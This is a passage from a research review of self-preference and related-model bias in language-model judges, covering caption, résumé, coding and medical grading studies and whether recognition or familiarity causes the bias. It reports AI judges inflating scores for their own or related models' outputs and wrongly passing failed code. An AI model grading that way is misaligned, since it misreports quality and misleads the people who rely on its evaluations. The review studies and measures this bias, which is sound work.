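All 12 models rated their own captions above the average, both with and without references. If each result were a coin toss, 12 out of 12 would happen about once in 4,100 attempts. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 0.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.64. Qwen's score is low partly because one other judge, LLaVA-1.5, rated Qwen's captions extremely low, which increased the standard deviation. Without that judge, Qwen's score rises to 0.93.

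These scores don't show how large the favouritism is. With 12 judges, the highest possible score is about 3.3, and a model reaches it whenever the other 11 agree exactly and it rates itself higher by any amount. InternVL's 3.02 means that its rating of itself stood out clearly from the other judges' ratings, but the gap in points may have been small.

Showing the judges reference captions didn't reliably help. It roughly halved GPT-4o's score, from 1.08 to 0.55, but raised Gemini's from 1.84 to 2.64 and Molmo-7B's from 0.86 to 2.62.

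In one example, Gemini wrote a caption that described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the other judges gave this caption a below-average score, but Gemini gave it full marks. As with the leap-year mistake, Gemini may simply have made the same error twice, once as writer and once as judge.

The result covers only short captions. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests more judges (26), but for compositional biases, which are a different kind of fault, so it can't confirm the finding.

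### Résumés by models and by people

A model's preference for its own text depends on whose text it is compared with, as well as on the task. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang compared how much models prefer their own text to human text with how much they prefer it to other models' text. They started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were common. Nine models each read every résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then acted as a judge, seeing only two summaries of the same person, in random order, and choosing the stronger candidate.

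The study's main figure is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the other. A figure of 82% therefore means that the judge chose its own in 91% of pairs and the other in 9%. (Xu, Li and Jiang describe such a judge as 82% more likely to choose its own, which understates the difference.)

Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones, by 26 to 98 points. A regression controlled for quality using each summary's length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, the six strongest preferences were between 67 and 82 points, and GPT-4o's was the largest.

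The regression controls well for the candidate, who is the same in both summaries, but not for how well each summary presents that candidate. Word counts and tone scores don't measure whether a summary mentions the right things. In an example from the study, the applicant's own summary begins with their wish for a customer service job that suits their friendly attitude, while GPT-4o's version mentions a degree, two languages and experience as a teacher and nursing aide. A judge that sees only these two texts has a good reason to choose GPT-4o's.

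Xu, Li and Jiang partly corrected this in a second version of the experiment, in which the models polished the human summary without adding or removing facts. After the same statistical adjustment, GPT-4o's preference was about 49 points instead of 82, and Llama-3.3-70B's was about 69 instead of 79. The added facts therefore probably accounted for much of GPT-4o's original preference, but a large preference for the reworded text remained.

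Eighteen people recruited online also compared summaries, without knowing who had written them. Three people worked on each of six comparisons, and each person judged 30 pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the raters preferred the human-written one. But the raters had the full résumé and were choosing the summary that represented it better, while the models were choosing the stronger candidate. The raters could therefore prefer an accurate summary of a modest career that a model would reject because it described a weaker candidate.

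### Why a human rival makes weaker evidence

A judge may choose its own summaries over human ones because it prefers model-written text in general, in which case it would also choose another model's summaries over human ones. GPT-4o seems to be such a judge. It chose its own summaries over human ones nearly every time, but it chose DeepSeek-V3's over its own in about 70% of pairs. It would presumably have preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to the human ones just as strongly, so its preference over human summaries is not specific to its own writing. A general preference for model-written text may also explain why Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest self-preference when the alternatives were human-written news summaries.

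When the competing output comes from another model, that model can judge the same pairs. Researchers can then use Panickssery and colleagues' check of whether the two models' preferences for their own outputs add up to more than 100%. The table gives the results for the three models that Xu, Li and Jiang tested against one another, before any adjustment for quality.

| Models | First model chose its own | Second model chose its own | Sum |
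|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 64.0% | 30.5% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 46.7% | 131.2% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5% | 50.8% | 123.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both prefer DeepSeek-V3's summaries, GPT-4o slightly more strongly. DeepSeek-V3's apparent bias toward its own summaries and GPT-4o's apparent bias against its own therefore mostly reflect a shared preference. In the other two rows, the sum is well above 100%, but Llama split its votes almost evenly, so guessing could explain the excess.

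The quality adjustment reduced DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own summaries to 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's. GPT-4o did not significantly prefer its own summaries to Llama's, and it still preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. With human raters as the standard, none of the three models showed a significant bias against another, but there were too few ratings to detect a moderate bias. For example, Llama's estimated bias against GPT-4o was 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47.

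The cause of the preference makes little difference to a job applicant. In Xu, Li and Jiang's simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than those who wrote their own summaries. If the judge prefers model-written text in general, the applicants who used the employer's model would have benefited from using a different model too.

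### Does the bias grow with capability?

In the résumé study, self-preference seems to grow with model size. Within the Llama models, the adjusted preference over human summaries was −1 point at 1 billion parameters, 12 at 3 billion and 79 at 70 billion. But a small model that can't tell two summaries apart will choose each about half the time and appear fair. The researchers also used the 1-billion and 3-billion models as extra voters to correct the larger ones. This cut GPT-4o's preference from 82 to 30 points, though replacing the two small models with coin tosses would have cut it to 41.

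Xu, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite trend in translation from Yoruba. Llama 2's overrating of its own output stopped growing after about five rounds in the 70-billion-parameter version but kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion versions. A judge scores well on this measure if it finds its own errors, and larger models are better at this. Studies with checkable answers and studies with model panels also found opposite trends. Roytburg and colleagues still found more self-preference in larger models after controlling for hard questions, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

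These measures aren't comparable. A larger model can find more of its errors, prefer polished prose more consistently and still favor its own answer in the few cases where it misses an error, so it can look fairer on one measure and more biased on another. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that capability mainly affects how consistently a judge chooses, and that a consistent judge may favor either its own answers or others'. Their larger Llama judges favored other models' answers more strongly, with biases of −0.001 at 3 billion parameters, −0.060 at 8 billion and −0.151 at 70 billion. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3, which have the same number of parameters and were equally accurate on the clear pairs, had biases of 0.024 and 0.226. Benchmark developers who replace a judge with a newer version of the same model would therefore have to measure the bias again.

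## Preference for related models

A benchmark can avoid self-preference by never letting a model grade its own answers, but this isn't enough if judges also favour related models. The judge and the generator may belong to the same family, like OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, which probably share a lot of training data. The generator may also have been trained on text that the judge generated. Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on answers from a larger one (the teacher). If the teacher later judges the student, it grades answers that imitate its own, even if a different company built the student.

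The evidence so far is mixed on whether language-model judges favor models from their own family. GPT models gained less than one place on average when GPT-4-Turbo ranked them on Arena-Hard. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

### Judges grading their own students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) directly studied student models, which are trained on text written by another model. They define preference leakage as the inflated scores a student gets when the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training text.

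GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, served as both teachers and judges. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions of both models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because the instruction-trained versions might already have learned from some other model's answers. The resulting student models answered the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, and the judges compared their answers in pairs.

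The leakage score for two judges is

score = ½ × [(own₁ − avg₁) / avg₁ + (own₂ − avg₂) / avg₂].

Here own₁ is the win rate the first judge gives its own student, and avg₁ is the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. Own₂ and avg₂ are defined the same way for the second judge and its student.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%, an average of 45.95%. Gemini's student got 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, an average of 54.05%. Each judge was therefore 9.15 points above the average for its own student, and the score is

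½ × (9.15 / 45.95 + 9.15 / 54.05) = ½ × (0.199 + 0.169) = 18.4%.

This score is almost the same as Panickssery and colleagues' check of whether two preferences add up to more than 100%. The two judges gave their own students 55.1% and 63.2%, which add up to 18.3 points over 100%. Dividing by the averages barely changes the result when the students are evenly matched. The score therefore has the same weaknesses. It doesn't show which judge is biased, and it can be high without favouritism if one judge guesses.

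| Judges (each also a teacher) | Mistral students, Arena-Hard | Mistral students, AlpacaEval | Qwen students, Arena-Hard | Qwen students, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
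| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −4.4% | −2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The scores for GPT-4o and Llama can't be distinguished from zero. All the highest-scoring pairs include Gemini, which suggests that Gemini is the biased judge. Li and colleagues also had three people compare the students' answers on 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to these human judgments, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

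But a fixed bias in Gemini doesn't fit the results for Claude. For the Mistral students on AlpacaEval, the first three rows imply a bias of about 18 points for Gemini and almost none for GPT-4o or Llama. Gemini's score with Claude should then be about 18 points higher than GPT-4o's, but it was slightly lower (7.1% against 8.6%). How much a judge favours its student seems to depend on the competing student. This would happen if the judges have different preferences and those of GPT-4o and Llama happen to be similar.

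### What raises or lowers the leakage score

To find out how close the relation has to be, the researchers varied it for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| What the students learned from | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by the judge | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Answers by a student of the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Answers by a student of the judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
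| Answers by a close relative of the judge | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Answers by a more distant relative of the judge | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of answers | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of the judge's answers, shown as examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The effect barely weakened when it passed through an intermediate model. In the second and third rows, the new student was trained only on text by an earlier student, not by the judge. A developer who has never used GPT-4o could therefore end up with a student that GPT-4o overrates by training on the output of a small open model.

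Belonging to the same model family mattered less. To test close relatives, Li and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge student models that had learned from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. To test more distant relatives, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. They attribute the older judges' lower score to differences in architecture and training data. But the older judges were also weaker, which could itself lower the score, since two judges that guessed at random would score zero whatever their relation to the students.

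The low score for training on the judge's choices is surprising, because those choices express the judge's preferences more directly than its answers do. Copying the judge's writing seems to have more effect than learning its preferences. But the two students in this test had first received the same training on human-written answers, so they may have differed less from each other, which would reduce disagreement between the judges.

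When the researchers replaced part of the judge's text with answers written by humans or various other models, the score fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced, with no threshold below which the effect disappeared. Smaller students tended to have higher scores. Among Llama 3 students, the average fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn recurring surface features, such as formatting. The average score was 32.1% with Chinese training data and questions, compared with 25.7% in English.

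Small differences between these figures may not mean much. Three repeated runs differed by only a point or two, but rewriting the judges' prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

### Style without recognition

The judges couldn't identify their own students' answers. When picking their student's answer from a pair, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The answers still contained clear traces of their teachers, since a small classifier that the researchers trained on the students' answers identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

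Removing some of these traces lowered the score. Qwen3-8B rewrote the answers to neutralise either style, formatting or wording while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini (now Gemini 2.0, because version 1.5 was no longer available), the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% with style neutralised, 9.8% with formatting neutralised and 11.2% with wording neutralised. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either style or formatting neutralised, and hardly fell with wording neutralised. Maths questions showed the least leakage, while writing and programming questions showed more.

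Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons to test remedies for GPT-4's bias towards student models such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Their measure, error bias, is equivalent to Wataoka and colleagues' equal-opportunity gap. Without any remedy, it was 17.8 points. A warning in the prompt didn't reduce it (18.3), and reasoning before the verdict reduced it only slightly (15.6). Estimating the bias on similar labelled examples and correcting for it lowered the measure to 7.3, but this requires human labels.

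The 17.8 points may not measure leakage. The paper's main text says that one answer in each pair came from a student, but its appendix says that the other came from GPT-4. If so, the figure would measure GPT-4's preference for its own answers over its students', and errors by the human voters could inflate it because GPT-4's answers were usually better.

The evidence from real leaderboards is also thin. AlpacaEval 2.0 used a version of GPT-4 as the judge, while LMArena ranks models by human votes. Among 41 models on both leaderboards, three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. The analysis included no comparison with unrelated models of similar strength.

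### Family ratios in rubric grading

Pombal and colleagues provide newer evidence on model families. Their family ratio works like their self-preference ratio but uses the failures of related models instead of the judge's own, so self-preference can't raise it.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
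| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.07 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.07 | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |

On the two benchmarks with objective criteria, nearly all the ratios are above 1. The evidence is strong on LiveCodeBench, where eleven of the twelve confidence intervals lie entirely above 1, and weak on IFEval, where most intervals include 1. On HealthBench, which has subjective criteria, the Gemma and GPT judges overlooked more failures by related models than by unrelated ones, while the Llama and Claude judges overlooked fewer.

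GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B are each other's only relatives in the study, so their large ratios on LiveCodeBench reflect how they marked each other. The ratios imply that GPT-5 wrongly passed about 22% of the tests that GPT-oss-120B's programs failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures and 20% of its own. The more likely explanation for this difference is that GPT-5's mistakes are hard to spot, since favouritism would explain it only if GPT-oss-120B favoured its relative more than itself.

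In the stricter check on GPT-5's self-preference, which used only programming tests that both models had failed, GPT-5's ratio was higher against GPT-oss-120B than against Claude Sonnet. It should have been lower if GPT-5 favoured its relative. On HealthBench the ratio was lower against GPT-oss-120B (1.30) than against Claude Sonnet (1.46), but the confidence intervals overlap. The ratio of 11.91 is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5 favours its family.

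On HealthBench, every judge's family ratio is within 0.10 of its self-preference ratio, except GPT-5's. Judges may treat related models' answers much as they treat their own, or models in the same family may make similar mistakes, which a given judge tends to catch or miss regardless of which model made them. Weak answers don't fully explain the low Llama ratios. When the researchers compared the Llama judges only with models of similar quality, the self-preference ratios were still 0.82 for Scout and 0.71 for Maverick.

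These results also differ from earlier findings for the same families. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored other models in its family, while the Claude 4.5 models rated each other more strictly on medical answers and more leniently on code. A family bias measured on one generation of models or one task therefore doesn't reliably predict the bias on another.

### Image descriptions and stories

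Four of the twelve image-description judges in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* use a version of Alibaba's Qwen as their language model, though they come from different developers. Pairing each of these four judges with the captions of each of the other three gives twelve combinations, and in nine of them the judge's score was higher than the other judges' scores would predict. If each result were a coin toss, nine or more would happen about 7% of the time. Nine was the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four models, so no more than a few groups can have had a higher one. The count does not measure how large the preferences were.

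LLaVA-1.5 favoured the captions of two later models in its line, by 1.40 standard deviations for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, the component that passes image information to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions that a larger LLaVA-NeXT model had written.

Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies. In the résumé study, GPT-4o had preferred another DeepSeek model's summaries to its own. Shared training text or similar design choices might explain the preference, but the researchers could not determine which because OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4o's training.

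In a small study from November 2026, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg had judges trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or family. Belonging to the same family also didn't help a judge recognise the character of the model that wrote a story. Judging stories is subjective, and preference leakage was stronger on subjective questions, so one might have expected a larger effect.

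### When is a model unrelated?

Researchers usually treat two models as related if they share a developer or name. This works poorly for models such as LLaVA-OneVision, which belongs to the LLaVA line but has a Qwen language model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B began as a Qwen model and was then trained on DeepSeek's output. Researchers who go by name alone could assign either model to one family and treat it as unrelated to a judge from the other.

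Developers also collect training data from the web, where text by language models is now common, and few say exactly what they used. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree and that how to define relatedness is an open question. The mixing experiment on preference leakage supports treating relatedness as a matter of degree, since even a small share of the judge's text had some effect.

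A judge's bias toward its own outputs can look smaller than it is if the judge also favours a comparison model that researchers don't know is related to it. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 40% of its own failed outputs and 20% of those from three models that the researchers consider unrelated, for a ratio of 2. If one of the three had been trained on the judge's text and the judge passed 40% of that model's failed outputs too, the average for the three would be 26.7% and the ratio only 1.5.

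The same problem affects measures that compare a judge with other judges. In Ansari and colleagues' medical test, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. If one of those seven fully shared each judge's preference for its own answers, the gap between the judge and the remaining six would be 1.42 places. Hidden relations can also exaggerate the measured bias. If a panel member is related to the rival model and favours its answers, the panel will give the rival too many wins, and a fair judge will appear to favour itself.

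Choosing judges from different developers reduces the risk of shared preferences but doesn't make the panel neutral. Li and colleagues suggest using a program to estimate from the text how closely two models are related, and adjusting the judge's scores accordingly. Their classifier had an easier task because it only had to choose among three student models whose training the researchers controlled, whereas a current model may have learned from many others, some of which had learned from one another.

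## Whether the judge responds to authorship or to familiar text

In the preference leakage study, judges favoured answers by their own student models even though they couldn't identify those answers when asked, so they must have been responding to something in the text. A judge grading its own writing might also recognise it and favour it for that reason. These two explanations are hard to separate because familiar wording is also a clue that the judge wrote the text.

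### Asking a model which summary it wrote

Panickssery and colleagues first tested whether models can recognise their own work. They told each model that it had written some of the news summaries from their preference test and that others had written the rest. They then showed it an article with two summaries and asked it to pick its own. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time against summaries by two other models and by people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance, with average scores between 0.48 and 0.54.

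All three models most easily distinguished their own summaries from human-written ones. Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its summaries from those of the two GPT models at all. GPT-4 was no better at ruling out Llama 2's summaries than GPT-3.5's, although one would expect Llama 2's to resemble its own less. When GPT-4 was shown one summary at a time, it rarely identified any as its own, including those it had written. GPT-4's ability to recognize its own writing may also be limited to news summaries. In an earlier test with ten-sentence fables, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) found GPT-3.5 more accurate than GPT-4, which scored below 50%.

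A correct answer doesn't prove recognition either. A model with no memory of writing anything could guess that the summary it prefers is its own. GPT-4 usually preferred its own summaries, so it would have scored well above 50% by guessing this way.

### Training models to recognise themselves

To find out whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, then measured their preferences again. The training pairs came from 500 articles in one of the two news collections, and the correct answer was always the model's own summary. They tested the models on the other 500 articles in that collection and on the second collection.

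They also trained control versions on tasks unrelated to authorship. These versions learned to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. The table shows average scores for some versions of GPT-3.5. A score of 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

| Training of GPT-3.5 | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference for own | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference for own |
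|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, 500 XSUM articles | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, 500 CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Readability, CNN/DailyMail | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Length, CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowels, CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

The model's preference for its own text rose with its ability to recognize that text, including on the dataset it had not trained on. The control versions showed the same relationship. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the obvious confounders can't explain the correlation.

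But recognition and preference match suspiciously closely, differing by less than 0.04 in every trained version in the table. The version trained on length had learned nothing about authorship or quality, yet on CNN/DailyMail it almost always attributed the other summary to itself and also preferred it. It had probably learned to pick the longer summary whatever the question was. The two questions share a layout and much of their wording, and both ask for a "1" or a "2", so the habit could easily carry over from one to the other. The versions trained on recognition may likewise have learned to pick their own summary in response to any question in this format. A simple test would be to ask them which summary is worse. If they still picked their own, the rise in "preference" would come from a change in how they answer and have little to do with what they favour.

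The evidence from Llama 2 is weaker. Panickssery and colleagues state that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but the highest average they publish for Llama 2 after that training is 0.793. Some of its other scores contradict each other. The version trained always to answer "1" has a recognition score of 0.949 on CNN/DailyMail, but its choice changed with the order of the summaries in 97.6% of cases. At that rate, a score averaged over both orders can't be above about 0.75.

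The researchers also checked whether the causation could run the other way, with models recognising their summaries because those summaries were better. Judges did not favour summaries by the trained models over summaries by the original ones (an average preference of 0.46), which rules out the possibility that training had improved the models' writing. The untrained GPT-4 may still have been picking the better summary when asked which was its own.

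Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't prove that the first causes the second, and that proof would require tools for examining a model's internals that did not yet exist. Further control tasks would help only up to a point. If a model recognises its summaries by their length, for example, then length is part of recognition and can't also count as a rival explanation. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any feature a judge rewards could also be one it uses to recognise its own text.

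Changing the labels gives more direct evidence, because the text stays the same. Panickssery and colleagues followed each summary with a note naming its source, either correctly or with the two sources swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so GPT-4 mostly followed the label. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4 had a much stronger preference to begin with, swapping the labels lowered it only from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset.

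GPT-4 can therefore respond to authorship when the prompt reveals it. But when the label names the model, the judge might vote for "GPT-4's summary" because it has learned that GPT-4 is good, rather than because it wrote the summary. The test also can't show what GPT-4 responds to in ordinary use, when summaries have no labels.

### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own answers because those answers are familiar to them, whether or not they recognise them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

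perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | prompt, w₁…wₜ₋₁)).

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token wₜ, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A two-token text with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A model usually gives its own text a low perplexity.

The researchers used the same Chatbot Arena conversations as for their equal-opportunity measure. For each pair of answers, they calculated the difference between the judge's perplexity for answer A and for answer B. They binned the pairs by this difference and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose A in each bin. Suppose that in the bin where A is somewhat more familiar to the judge, people choose A 55% of the time and the judge chooses it 70% of the time. The judge is then giving more weight than people do to familiarity,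 or to something correlated with it.

Four of the six judges, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b, responded more strongly to perplexity than people did. Wataoka and colleagues then divided the pairs again, into those where the judge had written answer A and those where it had written neither answer. If authorship itself mattered, a judge should choose A more often when it had written A, even within the same perplexity bin. The same four judges chose A at similar rates in both groups. The researchers concluded that the bias is essentially about perplexity, and that judges favour their own answers because these are usually more familiar to them.

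The result is evidence against these four judges giving their own text a bonus beyond the one it gets for being familiar. A judge might still recognize its own text by using familiarity as the sign of authorship. It would then treat any sufficiently familiar text as its own, and its votes would look the same as those of a judge that only favored familiar text.

This analysis leaves out GPT-4, the most biased judge by the researchers' measure, and GPT-3.5, because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for either model. Of the four judges that fit the hypothesis, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had shown much self-preference, and oasst-pythia-12b had appeared to underrate its own answers. So most of the evidence about the cause of self-preference comes from judges that had little of it. Wataoka and colleagues added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also responded more strongly to perplexity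 than people did. But the collection had no answers by these models, so the researchers couldn't check whether authorship made a difference.

Familiar text may also be better. Garbled or off-topic answers tend to have high perplexity, and a good judge should mark them down. Comparing the judge with people is meant to correct for this, but the voters' random errors pull their choices towards 50% in every bin. A more consistent judge would then seem to overreact to perplexity even if it judged only quality. This explanation is more plausible for the later Llama models than for Vicuna or Koala.

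### Newer judges and rubric grading

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open-weight judges from 2025. They used a ratio that compares how often a judge overlooks its own failures with how often it overlooks those of unrelated models. To control for familiarity, they sorted all the outputs graded by each judge into quarters by perplexity and calculated the ratio within each quarter. Judges' own outputs rarely fell outside the most familiar, lowest-perplexity quarter, so only that quarter gives a usable result. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, then calculated the ratio separately for its own outputs that it claimed and those that it didn't.

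| Benchmark | Ratio in the most familiar quarter (95% interval) | Ratio for own outputs the judge recognised | Ratio for own outputs it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference is more closely associated with recognition than with perplexity. Results on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench support this. Even when the comparison was limited to the familiar quarter of programs, judges overlooked more of their own failures than of others', and the ratio was much higher for programs they recognised. Familiarity can't fully explain these results unless the judges' own programs were still considerably more familiar than the others in that quarter, which is possible because a quarter is a wide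 band.

The IFEval results fit the familiarity explanation better. Recognition made little difference, since the ratio was about 1.1 for both recognised and unrecognised outputs, but in the most familiar quarter the ratio was no longer above 1. On HealthBench, these nine judges showed almost no self-preference.

Recognition could explain the gap between 1.88 and 0.72 on LiveCodeBench, but the effect could also run the other way. A judge that assesses a program as correct may be more likely to claim it, and will also be more likely to mark failed tests as passed. One check would be to examine other models' programs that the judge wrongly claimed. If it is just as lenient with those, its leniency depends on supposed authorship or a good impression of the program, not on who actually wrote it. The ratios also combine nine judges. If the judges that claim the most programs also have the strongest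 self-preference, a gap will appear even if recognition has no effect within any single judge.

This analysis excludes GPT-5, whose ratio on LiveCodeBench was about 20, because the researchers had no access to its perplexities and ran the recognition test only on the open-weight models. The role of familiarity therefore remains untested for the most biased judge, as it does in Wataoka and colleagues' study, where that judge was GPT-4.

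Pombal and colleagues examined output length for all twelve judges and found a clearer pattern on LiveCodeBench. The ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it showed no steady trend. The researchers suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. If so, judges favour their own outputs most where mistakes are hardest for them to find. This would be consistent with judges recognising their own work, but also with judges repeating a misunderstanding of the problem that they had when writing the output.

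### Replacing two words

Correlations like these don't show the direction of cause, so other researchers have changed the text and measured the effect on the votes. Mahbub and Feng, in a study published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, used their reading test, in which each answer is a chosen option with a written argument for it. They looked at pairs in which the judge's own option was wrong and the rival's was right. Judges that labeled an answer as their own in a separate recognition test on these pairs also tended to vote for it, with a correlation of 0.63.

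The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's own argument with synonyms. Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, picked the words, excluding common function words and any word that appeared in the question. After this change, the judges recognised their answers less often and voted for their own wrong answers less often. Both effects appeared across the judges, and recognition fell more for the stronger models.

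The synonyms might have made the answers worse, so Mahbub and Feng gave the same altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. These judges changed their votes much less. In a separate check, people compared 500 original and altered answers and considered them equal in quality. So any loss of quality from the synonyms can't explain most of the effect. The judge's belief in its answer can't explain most of it either, because the chosen option and the argument for it stayed the same.

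The experiment can't separate recognition from familiarity, though, because new words change both. Suppose a judge's argument is 60 tokens long, and the judge gave two of its tokens a probability of 0.5 each. Replacing them with synonyms that each have a probability of 0.005 multiplies perplexity by 100^(2/60), an increase of about 17%, so the argument becomes less familiar as well as harder to recognise. A judge that wrote neither answer would have found the original less familiar to begin with, so both explanations predict that it should react less to the synonyms.

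Mahbub and Feng found a similar effect in code. They changed the style of programs written by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, checking that each version still gave the same test results. Both models then recognised their own programs less often and were better at rejecting the faulty ones.

### When the judge rewrites its rival's answer

Style does not seem to be the whole cause of the bias. Mahbub and Feng tried to remove every difference in style by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. They expected the bias to fall further than it had with the synonyms, but it rose, and the judge picked out its original answer as its own more often.

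Familiar wording can't easily explain this, since the paraphrase should have made the two answers about equally familiar. The researchers' explanation is that when no difference in style is left, the judge votes for the answer it agrees with and assumes it wrote that answer. That would explain why the two scores rose together, and it means that a high recognition score doesn't always come from recognising the writing. A judge might also weaken an argument it disagrees with when paraphrasing it, which would raise the bias for a different reason.

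A further experiment tested whether judges favour their original answer or their own writing. The judge wrote an argument for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the correct option, which they had now argued for themselves. The two weaker judges became more likely to choose their original wrong option, now argued for by the rival. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong models favour text they recognise as their own, even over their original choice.

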